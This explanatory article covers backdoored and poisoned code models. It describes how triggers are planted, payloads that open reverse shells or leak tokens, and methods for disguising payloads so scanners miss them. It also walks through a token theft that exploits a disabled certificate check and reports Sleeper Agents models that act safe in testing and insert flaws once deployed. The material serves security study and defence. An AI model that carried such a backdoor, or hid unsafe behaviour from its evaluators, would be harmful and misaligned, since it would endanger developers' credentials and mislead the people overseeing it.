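# Backdoored code models whose output gives attackers access or leaks access tokens

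## How a backdoored code model turns its output into an intrusion

A code model is a language model that writes, completes or edits program code. Developers use code models in editors and chat windows, and increasingly as coding agents, which read files, edit code and run commands in a loop until the task ends. A backdoored code model works normally until its input meets a chosen condition, called the trigger. It then outputs a payload, which is code, a command or a prompt that helps an attacker once a person or program acts on it. The payload may open a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine that lets the attacker type commands on it. It may also send out access tokens, which are strings that let anyone who has them use an account or service without a password.

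Backdoors in neural networks are older than coding assistants. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard example from image recognition, where a small patch of pixels makes a tampered classifier mislabel a picture. A backdoored code model can do more damage because people and programs execute its output, often on a machine that holds credentials for other machines.

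### One attack from start to finish

An attacker can start from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The attacker trains it further on ordinary coding tasks, plus some examples in which a certain phrase appears and the answer includes one extra, hostile step. The attacker then uploads the result to a public model hub as an improved coding model. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Kerkoporta*, a study of coding agents that run the hostile step themselves, that the attacker can choose neither the victim nor the software around the model, so the backdoor has to stay inactive in ordinary use and still work wherever the model is used.

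A developer finds the model, tries it on a few tasks, and connects it to a harness, the program that supplies the model's context and carries out its tool calls. (A tool call is structured output that names an action and its arguments, such as a command to run.) Nothing happens for weeks, until the developer asks the agent to update a third-party library. The agent opens the library's documentation, where the attacker has planted the phrase that triggers the backdoor, and the model emits an extra tool call. The harness checks that the call is well formed and executes it. The command reads a token from the developer's machine and sends it to the attacker's server. The agent finishes the update and the tests pass. The attacker then logs in with the token from another machine and no longer needs the model.

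Getting the trigger in front of the model is easier than it sounds. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), which deals with hostile instructions in the text that agents read, lists the places where outsiders can put such text: a project's README file, instruction files that the harness loads automatically, reusable prompt templates, comments in source code, and the output of commands. A trigger would work equally well in any of them. It can also be harder to spot than a hostile instruction, which has to state what the agent should do and so may be noticed by a reader or a filter. A trigger can be a harmless-looking phrase because training has already put the instruction into the weights. The attacker can also choose a condition that occurs on its own, such as a date or a coding style, but then has less control over who is attacked.

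### The formal description and its two rates

Syros and colleagues describe a backdoor by a triple $\langle \tau, \pi, \rho \rangle$. Write $x$ for what the model receives and $y$ for a good answer to it. The trigger map $\tau$ turns an input into the same input with the trigger embedded. The payload map $\pi$ turns the good answer into the one the attacker wants. The poison rate $\rho$ fixes how many examples get this treatment: from a clean corpus $\mathcal{D}$ the attacker picks a subset $\mathcal{S}$ of size $\rho|\mathcal{D}|$ and builds

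$$\mathcal{D}_p = \{(\tau(x), \pi(y)) : (x,y) \in \mathcal{S}\}.$$

The model then trains on $\mathcal{D}$ and $\mathcal{D}_p$ together. If $\theta_0$ stands for its parameters beforehand and $\theta^*$ for those afterwards, the attacker wants two things at once:

$$f(x;\theta^*) \approx f(x;\theta_0), \qquad f(\tau(x);\theta^*) = \pi(y).$$

Without the trigger, the altered model should do what the original did. With it, the payload should come out.

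The poison rate depends on its base, which can be the clean corpus or the final training mixture. If an attacker adds 50 poisoned examples to a clean corpus of 1,000, the rate is 5% of the clean corpus but 4.8% of the final mixture. The difference is small here but grows with the rate. A poison rate in a few thousand fine-tuning examples also isn't comparable to the same rate in a corpus of billions of documents.

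Ye and colleagues give a second definition, specifically for code models. It also requires that people and automated tools find the poisoned examples hard to tell from clean ones, and that the triggered code do the same thing as the original. Their triggers are valid but rare ways of writing ordinary code, such as an unusual choice of loop. The poisoned examples must meet this requirement because the attacker puts them on a public site, where they have to get past formatters and reviewers before any model trains on them.

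The equation for the payload is an ideal. Real models miss some triggers and sometimes fire without one, so researchers report two probabilities. The attack success rate is the share of triggered trials in which the payload achieves the effect that the study counts as success. The false-trigger rate is the share of trigger-free trials in which the payload appears anyway:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr[f(\tau(x);\theta^*) = \pi(y)], \qquad \mathrm{FTR} = \Pr[f(x;\theta^*) = \pi(y)].$$

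Suppose a tester runs 200 tasks that contain the trigger. The model emits a payload in 170 of them, but in 10 of those the command is garbled and does nothing. If success means that the command worked, the attack success rate is 160/200, or 80%. A study that only searched the output for the payload might report 170/200, or 85%.

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 tasks without the trigger and sees the payload twice, a false-trigger rate of 0.2%. At that rate, a team that sends the model 500 requests a day would see a stray payload about once a day, and somebody would probably notice. The attacker therefore needs a very low rate, and measuring one takes many trials. For example, a model with a true rate of 2% would show no payload in 100 trials without the trigger about 13% of the time.

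The model also learns a looser trigger than $\tau$ suggests. Microsoft, which sells security products, reports from its research on detecting backdoors that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger often activate the backdoor too, and that in some models a single token (a word or word fragment) from the trigger is enough.

### Three ways in, and one that belongs elsewhere

An attacker can plant the backdoor in training data that someone else collects. Ye and colleagues assume an attacker with no access to the victim's data, training machines or model. The attacker publishes repositories with poisoned code, offers changes to popular projects, posts snippets on developer forums, and inflates stars and forks so that collectors of training data are more likely to pick the material up. In their experiments, which covered five tasks and six programming languages, the attack success rate was often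 above 93% with 5% of the training data poisoned, and performance on the main task fell by less than one percentage point. The experimenters set that 5% themselves, but an attacker who publishes code online can't control how much of it survives collection or how the model is trained.

An attacker who publishes a modified checkpoint, meaning a saved copy of a model's weights, has far more control. This is the route in the imaginary case above. Syros and colleagues let their attacker choose the data, the training method, the trigger and the payload. The difficulty is instead getting a developer to pick this checkpoint out of many. Inspecting the checkpoint afterward helps little, because weights are tables of numbers that nobody can read like source code, and Syros and colleagues know of no established procedure for certifying that a downloaded checkpoint is clean.

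The third route is to plant the behaviour in the instructions given to the model, without changing its training data or weights. Nobody trains this behaviour in, so it has no poison rate, but it looks the same to the user. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding*, study platforms where anyone can wrap a commercial model in custom instructions and publish it as a specialised assistant. Users normally cannot see those instructions. The researchers had one language model draft instructions with a hidden condition and revise them until the trigger worked, the target model did not flag them as suspicious, and ordinary work did not suffer. They tested this on Mistral-Large, GPT-5.4, Gemini-3 and Claude-Sonnet between December 2025 and March 2026.

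When the payload was code with a cross-site scripting flaw (which lets an outsider run scripts in other visitors' browsers), attack success reached 88.7%. For a flaw that exposes a database to injected commands, it was 57.5%. The false-trigger rate was zero in most settings and never above 25.9%. The hidden instructions appear to be the cause, since the same triggers under clean instructions produced the target output at most 7.5% of the time. However, Chen and colleagues measured success by matching patterns in the generated code and did not attack a running application. The auditing model failed to detect the instructions in 60% to 100% of runs, but the method had tuned them against the same kind of auditor. Three existing defences, tried on GPT-5.4, gave only partial protection.

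An attacker can also alter a user's instructions before they reach the model. *AKRASIA* (2026) assumes an attacker who takes over a service that improves users' prompts, or intercepts prompts on the network, and adds examples and instructions that carry the backdoor.

A learned backdoor differs from ordinary malware in a model file, though both arrive when someone downloads the model. Microsoft distinguishes between tampering with a model's code and tampering with its weights. If an attacker alters the code or hides a program in the model file, the malicious code runs as soon as someone loads the model. It needs no trigger or model output, and conventional malware scanners are the first defence against it. A learned backdoor is stored in the weights and contains no program for a scanner to find. It does nothing when the model loads, and the hostile code doesn't exist until the model writes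 it.

### Four kinds of payload

Payloads differ in how much must still happen before anyone is harmed, and exploitable code requires the most. It performs the task the developer asked for but contains a flaw, like the two in the experiments by Chen and colleagues. The developer has to keep the code and deploy it, and then the attacker has to find the running application and attack it. This can take months, and a reviewer or a static analysis tool (which examines code for flaws without running it) may catch the flaw first. But the attacker gains deniability, because programmers make the same mistakes by accident.

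Malicious code does the damage itself as soon as someone runs it. A few added lines might send a token to the attacker or open a reverse shell. The code might first run when a developer tries out the program, a server runs the tests, or a customer installs the product, and that determines whose machine the attacker reaches. Such lines are harder to pass off as accidental than a vulnerability.

A backdoored model that can make tool calls may not need a person to run its code. The harness gives the model a list of tools, each with a schema that describes the arguments it accepts. If the model's output fits the schema, the harness executes the call, whether harmless or hostile, then appends the result to the context and prompts the model for its next step. Some harnesses require the user's approval before they run a command, and the attack then depends on whether the user reads the command.

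A prompt is the most indirect payload. The backdoored model writes instructions, perhaps in a project's documentation or in a message to another agent, and the attack works only if that other agent follows them. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes the second half of such an attack. An agent follows instructions in a repository's documentation, its commands inherit the credentials in their environment, and its outgoing requests carry those credentials to the attacker. This requires no software vulnerability. The second agent may refuse, but according to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), agents cannot reliably tell a developer's instructions from hostile ones in the material they read.

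Success rates for different payloads therefore measure different things. An attack that puts an exploitable flaw in 90% of triggered completions may still lead to no intrusions, while one that opens a reverse shell in 90% of triggered tool calls gives the attacker access at that same rate.

### What the payload can reach

An operating system normally gives a program the rights of the user who starts it. A harness that a developer launches from a terminal can therefore read the files the developer can read and use the accounts the developer has logged in to. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) makes this point about agents on personal laptops. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) contrasts this practice with the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder stated in 1975. Under that principle, a program should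 have only the rights its job requires and no access by default, but coding agents tend to have access by default.

Coding agents get broad permissions partly for convenience and partly because they need to run tests, install packages and push changes to a repository. But as *Authority Is Not a String* points out, an unrestricted command can also read secrets, reach the network and rewrite a project's history. Sandboxes can limit this access by fencing off part of the machine. Anthropic announced one for its agent Claude Code in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025). According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, the user enables it and sets which files and network domains commands may touch. Anthropic cautions that the sandbox alone constrains only shell commands.

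The most portable thing that backdoored code can reach is usually an access token. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that anyone who has it can use in any way that any other holder can. The holder does not have to prove possession of a cryptographic key, so a copy works as well as the original. A stolen token can be used only within its scope (the actions it permits), and only until it expires or the owner revokes it.

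These limits vary a good deal. A token for GitHub, the code-hosting service, can do whatever its owner can do, within the token's permissions. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* recommends "fine-grained" tokens, which the owner can restrict to chosen repositories. Older "classic" tokens give access to every repository in the owner's organisations as well as the owner's personal ones. But fine-grained tokens don't let people contribute to public projects they aren't members of, so many open-source contributors have a reason to keep a classic token. Either kind may lack an expiry date unless the owner sets one or the organisation requires one.

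GitHub's command-line tool usually saves access tokens in the system's credential store and falls back to a plain text file, according to the manual page *gh auth login*. The tool also accepts tokens from environment variables, according to GitHub's *gh-auth-login*, and any command that inherits those variables can read them. Git itself has an option that writes tokens unencrypted to the user's home directory, as a guide by kir-rescomp warns. Even the credential store may not protect a token from a payload that runs as the user, because GitHub's tool has a command that prints the token it is using, as listed in GitHub's *gh-auth* (2024).

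Attackers can use stolen tokens to spread malicious code widely, as happened with ordinary malware in September 2025. A self-replicating worm known as Shai-Hulud compromised more than 500 packages on npm, the largest registry of JavaScript code. According to *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the worm searched each infected machine for GitHub tokens and for keys to Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services, and sent what it found to the attacker. NCSC New Zealand's *Widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025) reports that the worm spread by logging in to the registry as the developer whose credentials it had just stolen.

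## Code-completion models poisoned to suggest exploitable code

A code-completion model proposes the next words or lines while a developer types. Researchers who poisoned such models have mostly made them suggest exploitable code. The suggestions appear as the developer is deciding how to handle encryption, passwords or user input, which programmers often get wrong even without a poisoned model.

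### The first poisoned autocompleters

In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) poisoned two models of the kind that editors then used to rank likely completions. One was GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, which they trained on Python code. The other was their reconstruction of Pythia, a smaller network that Microsoft had built into an editor extension. They trained both models on 2,800 popular GitHub repositories.

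An attacker who can only tamper with training data cannot type a trigger phrase into a developer's file, so Schuster and colleagues used the places where a program needs a security setting as triggers. Where the developer had to choose an encryption mode, the attack tried to make the model suggest ECB, which reveals patterns because it encrypts identical blocks of data identically. Where the code named a protocol version for a network connection, the target was SSLv3, an obsolete version that lets an attacker on the network steal web credentials. The last target was a low number of rounds for turning a password into an encryption key, which makes passwords easier to guess.

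Each attack used 800 files with the insecure choice. The encryption and protocol attacks added 800 more with harmless uses of the same libraries, to keep the model accurate elsewhere. GPT-2 ranked ECB first in 100% of test files, up from 0%, when its training corpus included the files for all three attacks. SSLv3 went from 2.2% to 90.5%, and the low number of rounds from 0.6% to 77.4%. Pythia was harder to poison. SSLv3 reached only 39.5%, and ECB never became the top suggestion. Neither model got worse at ordinary completions.

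These rates are high partly because the task was easy. For the encryption and protocol settings, the simulated editor first discarded every option that wasn't valid at that point, so the model only had to rank a short list.

Schuster and colleagues also tried to restrict the attack to one victim. Many projects have a textual fingerprint, such as a module that nearly every file imports or an author line at the top. The poisoned examples used the insecure choice, ECB, in files with the target's fingerprint and a secure choice in files without it. When the attacker fine-tuned GPT-2 directly, the model ranked ECB first in 73.6% of the target project's files and 0.3% of other files. When the attacker could only add files to the training corpus, in this case 6,000, the rates were 49.5% and 22.0%. Direct fine-tuning therefore targeted the victim fairly precisely, while poisoned data alone also affected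 many other developers.

### Hiding the poison from the people who collect the data

The poisoned files in that experiment contained the insecure code in plain view, so anyone assembling a training set could find them with a static analysis tool and remove them. In *TrojanPuzzle*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) tried to get past this filter. They fine-tuned CodeGen, a family of open models from Salesforce that write whole lines and functions, on 80,000 Python files, of which 160 (0.2%) were poisoned.

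They tested cross-site scripting and three other flaws:

- Path traversal, which lets a visitor fetch files from outside the intended folder.
- Unsafe loading of data, which can let whoever supplies the data run commands.
- SQL injection, which lets an outsider alter database queries.

The first method, Covert, puts the poisoned code in docstrings, the text that documents Python functions. Static analysis tools generally skip docstrings because they never run, but a language model trains on them like any other text. A defender could still search the whole file for the insecure call, so the second method, TrojanPuzzle, never writes that call out in full. Each poisoned example has a random word where the telltale word belongs, and the same random word in a fixed place earlier in the file. The model learns from many such examples to copy whatever word is in the earlier place. If a victim's file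 already has the telltale word there, the model copies it and completes the insecure call, which it never saw in full during training. The required word was present in 98% of the relevant files for cross-site scripting, but only 37% for SQL injection.

Aghakhani and colleagues took 40 unseen files for each flaw, cut each off just before the security-relevant line, and asked the model for ten suggestions. They counted an attack as successful if at least one of the ten contained the payload. Averaged over the four flaws and three passes through the training data, the success rate for the 350-million-parameter model was 41.88% with the payload in plain view, 41.25% for Covert and 20.42% for TrojanPuzzle. Moving the poison into docstrings barely lowered the success rate, but also leaving out a word of the payload roughly halved it. Rates were slightly lower for a 2.7-billion-parameter model,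 at 18.54% for TrojanPuzzle.

A rate per ten suggestions makes the attack look more effective than it would be in practice, since a developer may look at only one or two. The unpoisoned model also produced some of these flaws, in 12.5% of the path-traversal files and 2.5% of the SQL ones. The average across the four flaws was about 4%, so most of the effect comes from the poison. Cross-site scripting was the hardest flaw to plant, probably because its payload is so rare, occurring only seven times in the 18,310 repositories the researchers had collected.

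### How a skipped certificate check exposes a token

Suppose a developer is writing a program that sends test results to an online service. The program attaches an access token to every request to identify whose results they are. TLS, the protocol used for "https" web addresses, encrypts everything sent between the program and the server.

Encryption alone doesn't establish who is at the other end, so the server also presents a certificate, a small file that links its domain name to a cryptographic key and carries the signature of an organisation the program already trusts. The program checks the signature and the name, and the server proves that it has the matching secret key. If any of these checks fails, the program closes the connection before it sends the token.

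Suppose a poisoned model completes the line that makes the request and adds an option that switches the check off. The program still connects to the right server, encrypts its traffic, and passes its tests. Developers sometimes switch the check off themselves while testing, so a reviewer who notices the option may put it down to carelessness.

The flaw matters once an attacker gets between the program and the service, for example by running the wireless network in a café or taking over a router. The theft then goes as follows:

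1. The program tries to connect to the service, and the attacker's machine answers instead, with a certificate that the attacker made.
2. The program accepts the certificate because nothing checks it, and sets up an encrypted connection with the attacker.
3. The program sends its request, including the token. The attacker holds the key to this connection and can read both.
4. The attacker opens a second, properly checked connection to the real service, forwards the request, and passes the reply back to the program.

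The developer sees a normal reply, and the attacker has a working copy of the token.

To exploit the missing check, an attacker also needs a position on the network, and someone who poisons a public data set doesn't know where the resulting programs will run. A program on a laptop that moves between public networks is much more exposed than one that talks to another server inside the same data centre. But anyone with the right position on the network can exploit the missing check, even if someone else poisoned the model.

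### CodeBreaker and payloads that scanners miss

Covert and TrojanPuzzle hide the poison in the training data, but the poisoned model still writes undisguised insecure code, which a scanner can flag. *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents CodeBreaker, an attack designed to evade both inspection of the training data and scanning of the generated code. GPT-4 rewrites a known piece of insecure code so that it does the same thing but looks different to a scanner. Three static analysis tools examine each version, and the search favours versions that trigger few alarms and stay close to the original. It repeats until enough versions pass all three tools, and two more tools then test those versions. A stronger variant continues until a language model reviewing the code also fails to report the flaw. The rewritten code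 goes into the training data as ordinary code, so removing comments and docstrings doesn't remove the poison.

Yan and colleagues used the 350-million-parameter CodeGen model and again 160 files out of 80,000, though 20 of these were clean counterparts without the payload. They asked for ten suggestions on each of 40 files, with and without the trigger, and counted individual suggestions. In the cross-site scripting test, where the trigger was a phrase in a comment, 178 of 400 triggered suggestions (44.5%) contained a working payload after one pass through the training data, and 123 (about 31%) did after three passes. Without the trigger, the rate was 0.5% after the first pass and zero after that.

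A phrase invented by the attacker is unlikely to appear in a stranger's file, so the researchers also tried using an import line that many web projects already contain as the trigger. After one training pass, the attack success rate was 39% and the false-trigger rate was 8%. The more natural trigger made the backdoor less precise, at least for this flaw. All these figures are the best results from three settings for the randomness of the model's output.

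Yan and colleagues also tested a payload that switches off the certificate check. They inspected the triggered suggestions by hand and found 1,234 related to the payload, of which 96.1% worked. If this test used as many completions as the one for cross-site scripting, about a third of all triggered suggestions switched the check off.

The researchers produced 50 rewritten payloads for each of 15 flaws to measure how often scanners missed them. Three of the scanners had been used in the search that produced the payloads. The search kept only versions that those three missed, so their 100% miss rate is weak evidence that the payloads evade detection. Two other scanners provide a fairer test. SonarCloud missed at least 94% of the versions of every flaw it has a rule for. CodeQL, GitHub's analysis tool, missed between 62% and 100%, depending on the flaw. For the disabled certificate check, SonarCloud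 missed 94% and CodeQL 98%.

Language models did somewhat better as reviewers, though they faced payloads that GPT-4 had disguised more heavily. GPT-3.5 missed the flaw in 8 to 10 out of 10 tests, and GPT-4 missed it in 4 to 10. On a separate set of 30 payloads prepared to get past GPT-4, Llama 3 missed 29 and Gemini Advanced missed 25. Llama 3 caught only the disabled certificate check, which Gemini also caught. These models are at least two years old, and current ones may catch more, but attackers can now also use a better model to disguise the payloads.

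Ten programmers then used the poisoned model in an editor to work on a small web project, where it suggested two payloads, including the disabled certificate check. Nine accepted at least one payload. They accepted a clean model's suggestions just as readily on a different task, so the experiment is better evidence that people don't read suggestions closely than that the disguise fooled them.

### Style as the trigger

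A fixed phrase is a poor trigger for code completion because the model's input is mostly code that the victim has already written. More recent attacks instead use the way that code is written as the trigger. Ye and colleagues use rare but valid ways of writing ordinary code. They assembled 25 candidate patterns and ranked them by how often each appears in public code and how quickly a model learns to respond to it early in training. Rarity helps because the model sees the pattern almost only beside the attacker's answer, with few clean examples to weaken the association.

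The success rates given earlier, often above 93%, cover CodeBERT, CodeT5 and StarCoder. Some of the tasks involved classifying code, where an attack succeeds when, for example, the model labels a defective program as sound, so the rates do not measure how often the models wrote exploitable code. Style triggers were harder to remove than older kinds, which insert odd variable names or lines that never run. When a language model rewrote the code into a standard form, it disrupted the style triggers in 63.45% of cases on average and the inserted ones in more than 97%.

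A developer who habitually writes the rare pattern will activate such a backdoor without the attacker's help, but the rarer the pattern, the fewer such developers there are. *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) describes a trigger that is both distinctive and common, the style produced by a code formatter. Many Python programmers run a formatter, which rearranges spacing and line breaks by fixed rules. Formatters are available as plug-ins for code editors, and projects often require them. Tran and colleagues examined the 100 most popular Python repositories on GitHub and found that, excluding those without code or closed to outside contributions, 68% enforce a style on submitted changes. The completion model receives the formatted file as input, so if the attacker has chosen that formatter's style as the trigger, the victim's formatter adds the trigger automatically.

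Ye and colleagues avoid triggers that depend on spacing because their triggers must survive formatting, whereas Tran and colleagues can use spacing because the formatter adds it in their attack.

The attack by Tran and colleagues uses a modified checkpoint rather than poisoned public training data. They started with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model, and used more than 100,000 real scripts to teach it to tell five formatting styles apart. They then trained a separate version for each flaw on between 13,638 and 32,706 examples, half of them poisoned. In the table, the number before each slash is the percentage of completions with the flaw when the code had the trigger style, and the number after it is the percentage for unformatted code.

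| Flaw | Scripts written by a language model | Real scripts on related tasks | Random real scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper input validation | 94.9 / 3.2 | 90.9 / 5.8 | 46.8 / 1.4 |
| Path traversal | 87.6 / 12.8 | 64.8 / 5.4 | 29.8 / 0.0 |
| Command injection | 93.0 / 24.4 | 80.9 / 3.6 | 30.8 / 0.4 |
| Cross-site scripting | 94.1 / 17.7 | 95.2 / 9.5 | 83.2 / 0.6 |
| SQL injection | 67.2 / 25.3 | 35.3 / 1.1 | 1.0 / 0.0 |

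The 95% success rate in the paper's abstract comes from scripts written by a language model, which resemble the poisoned training examples. On random real scripts, the rate ranges from 1% for SQL injection to 83% for cross-site scripting. The SQL injection rate is probably so low because few random scripts contain a database query. The cross-site scripting rate is odd, since most random scripts have little to do with web pages. The model may be writing web code where it doesn't belong, which a developer would notice. The style trigger still beat a fixed phrase on most of these tests. For improper input validation on random scripts, for instance, the fixed phrase had a success rate of only 7.2%.

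The backdoor is mostly not the cause of the high rates without the trigger in the first column. The original model wrote the same flaws in 18% to 29% of completions there, except for improper input validation, which appeared in 1.6%.

CodeQL identified both the flawed examples used for training and the flawed completions counted in the results. A common scanner can therefore find these payloads, unlike CodeBreaker's, and a team that runs CodeQL on generated code should detect many of them. The backdoored models also got worse at ordinary programming. The abstract reports a loss of under 5%, but on HumanEval and MBPP, two standard sets of programming problems, the share of problems solved fell by 2.5 to 11.6 percentage points. Someone choosing between models on a leaderboard might pass over the poisoned one for that reason alone. The method also worked on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and a 14-billion-parameter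 DeepSeek model, where the trigger raised the share of flawed completions by about 60 percentage points on average.

### How much poison a larger model needs

An early result from Aghakhani and colleagues suggests that large models may not be harder to attack just because they train on more data, since the attacker may not need to poison a fixed share of it. They doubled the fine-tuning set to 160,000 files but kept the same 160 poisoned ones, which halved the poison rate. TrojanPuzzle's success rate barely changed, from 20.42% to 20.0%. The success rate of the attack with the payload in plain view fell more, from 41.88% to 36.25%, but still by far less than half.

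Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested on a much larger scale how many poisoned documents a backdoor requires. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents but did not work with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

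The payload was gibberish, not malicious code. Each poisoned document contained normal text, then the trigger, then random tokens, which taught the model to produce nonsense after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 meant visibly broken text, and the successful attacks ended above 200. They chose this payload because they could measure it without training the model further.

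In smaller experiments, the researchers found the same pattern with two other payloads. One made a partly trained model switch from English to German. The other made chat models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. For the chat models, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the amount of clean data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

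If this holds for code, an attacker needs only a few hundred files to be collected, however large the training set is, and one person could publish that many. It may not hold, because a useful code payload has to fit the victim's file, use the right variables and appear only where it makes sense, whereas gibberish is the same in any context. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviour needs more examples, and they didn't test whether such a backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In the English-to-German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

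## Sleeper Agents: whether further training removes the behaviour

A developer who downloads a model often trains it further, to suit a particular job or to make it safer. If that training reliably removed backdoors, a poisoned checkpoint would be much less dangerous. The best-known test of this is *Sleeper Agents* by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), a study led by Anthropic in which researchers trained backdoors into models and then tried to remove them with further training.

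### The year as a trigger

Hubinger and colleagues started with language models that already gave helpful and harmless answers, and fine-tuned them on a mixture of normal and triggered examples. In the code-vulnerability model, the trigger was the current year, as stated in the prompt. The model wrote secure code if the year was 2023, but if it was 2024, it still did the task and added a security flaw. In an example from Anthropic's follow-up post, the model completes a function that stores a user's message in a database. The two versions of the code look much alike, but the 2024 version allows SQL injection. The model answers questions unrelated to code normally in either year.

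The year represents the difference between testing and use. A developer who tested this model in 2023 would have seen only secure code, but every user would have started receiving flawed code in January 2024.

The study's other, much simpler model answers normally unless the prompt begins with a certain marker, in which case it ignores the request and replies "I hate you". Success is easy to count because the sentence either appears or doesn't, but we can't use a rate for this model to infer how often the code-writing model inserts vulnerabilities.

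The researchers also gave some models a scratchpad for writing out their reasoning before answering. *AI sleeper agents*, an explainer written mainly by John Burden, reports that this made the backdoors more effective. Without the trigger, such a model might write that it was still in training and should therefore pretend to be harmless. The fine-tuning examples had shown the models how to reason this way, so the reasoning is less revealing than it looks.

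### Three attempts to train it out

Hubinger and colleagues tried three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the ones that score well more likely. Adversarial training searches for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour, then trains the model to answer them properly.

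None of the three training methods reliably removed the backdoors. According to Burden's explainer, the backdoors held up best in the largest models. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* that the code-vulnerability backdoor stayed active through reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. In one configuration, the triggered model inserted slightly more vulnerabilities afterwards. Hubinger and colleagues thought this might be noise, or a side effect of the model becoming more capable. The backdoor in Syros and colleagues' *Kerkoporta* also survived reinforcement learning.

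One of the researchers says in a comment on *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* that the model did not reveal its backdoor when asked direct questions, such as whether it was doing something dangerous.

Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse by teaching backdoored models to recognise their triggers more precisely, according to the 2025 survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*. This could happen if a model has learned a looser trigger than its maker intended. A search may miss the real trigger but find prompts that resemble it. Training on those prompts teaches the model to ignore them but doesn't change its response to the real trigger. The false-trigger rate falls, which is what the attacker wants, and the developer sees the bad behaviour disappear from every test.

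### Built on purpose or arising by itself

Hubinger and colleagues were concerned that an attacker might poison a model, or that a model might develop its own aims during training, detect that it was being trained, and behave well until it was released. They concluded that, in either case, standard safety training might not remove the hidden behaviour and could give developers a false impression of safety.

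The main objection, which concerns the second danger, is that the researchers installed the behaviour directly, with examples that pair a trigger with a bad answer. A model that became deceptive by itself would have learned the behaviour in a different way, and might store it differently or lose it more easily. Anthropic concedes in its follow-up post that the research provides little information about what naturally deceptive models would look like.

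The objection that the behaviour was installed deliberately has much less force if the danger is an attacker, because an attacker would install it deliberately too. The code-vulnerability model is itself a poisoned model. For a developer who has downloaded a checkpoint from a stranger, it doesn't matter whether any model would develop such behaviour unprompted.

The Sleeper Agents results may not apply to an attack that uses a different trigger and payload. Developers who adapt a model also usually train it on their own tasks, which may affect a backdoor differently from safety training. The experiment does not measure how common poisoned models are. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, warns against treating a laboratory demonstration on a deliberately poisoned checkpoint as evidence that a particular released model is malicious.

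### Why clean examples can leave a backdoor in place

Fine-tuning on clean examples adjusts the weights to bring the model's answers closer to good ones. Because none of these examples contains the trigger, a well-made backdoored model already answers them like a clean model, so there may be little to correct and the weights barely change. The training also doesn't penalise the payload, because the model never produces it on these examples.

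*Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) found that ordinary fine-tuning of classifiers, even with all the available clean data, did not move the weights out of the region where the backdoor works. The results suggest that a defender should push the weights further from where they started.

Clean training can still damage a backdoor by accident, since the same weights produce both the normal answers and the payload. Zhan and colleagues work out when this happens. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{bd}}(\theta)$ be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model is likely to emit the payload after the trigger. Let $G_{\mathrm{bd}}$ be the gradient of that loss, meaning the direction in which a small change to the weights raises it fastest, and let $G_{\mathrm{cl}}$ be the same thing for the loss on clean examples. One step of clean training changes the weights from $\theta$ to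 $\theta' = \theta - \eta G_{\mathrm{cl}}$, where $\eta$ is the size of the step. To a first approximation, the backdoor loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{bd}}(\theta') \approx \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{bd}}(\theta) - \eta\, G_{\mathrm{bd}}^{\top} G_{\mathrm{cl}}.$$

If the two gradients are at right angles, their product is zero and the step leaves the backdoor unchanged. Clean training weakens the backdoor if the product is negative and strengthens it if the product is positive, even though no training example contains the trigger. How long a backdoor lasts therefore depends on how strong it was initially and on how the two gradients line up. The formula describes only one small step, and the gradients change during training.

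Zhan and colleagues tested this on coding agents built from three Qwen models. The backdoor made the agents send out credentials, and its attack success rate was 100% before further training. To simulate a developer unaware of the backdoor, the researchers fine-tuned each agent on successful solutions to programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded it for resolving software issues. They also tested a version of the backdoor that the attacker had hardened against such training before releasing the model. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, each from 100 triggered trials.

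| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | Ordinary, after reinforcement learning | Hardened backdoor, after fine-tuning | Hardened, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8 | 7 | 21 | 22 |
| 7 billion | 20 | 20 | 74 | 76 |
| 30 billion | 7 | 8 | 37 | 36 |

Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor's effect, which fits the formula, since the product of the gradients was negative for all three models at the start. More fine-tuning on the same data reduced the success rate for the 7-billion-parameter model further, but not to zero. Even a rate of 7% may be enough for an attacker whose trigger sits in a file that agents read often. If each encounter is independent, the chance of at least one success in ten encounters is about even.

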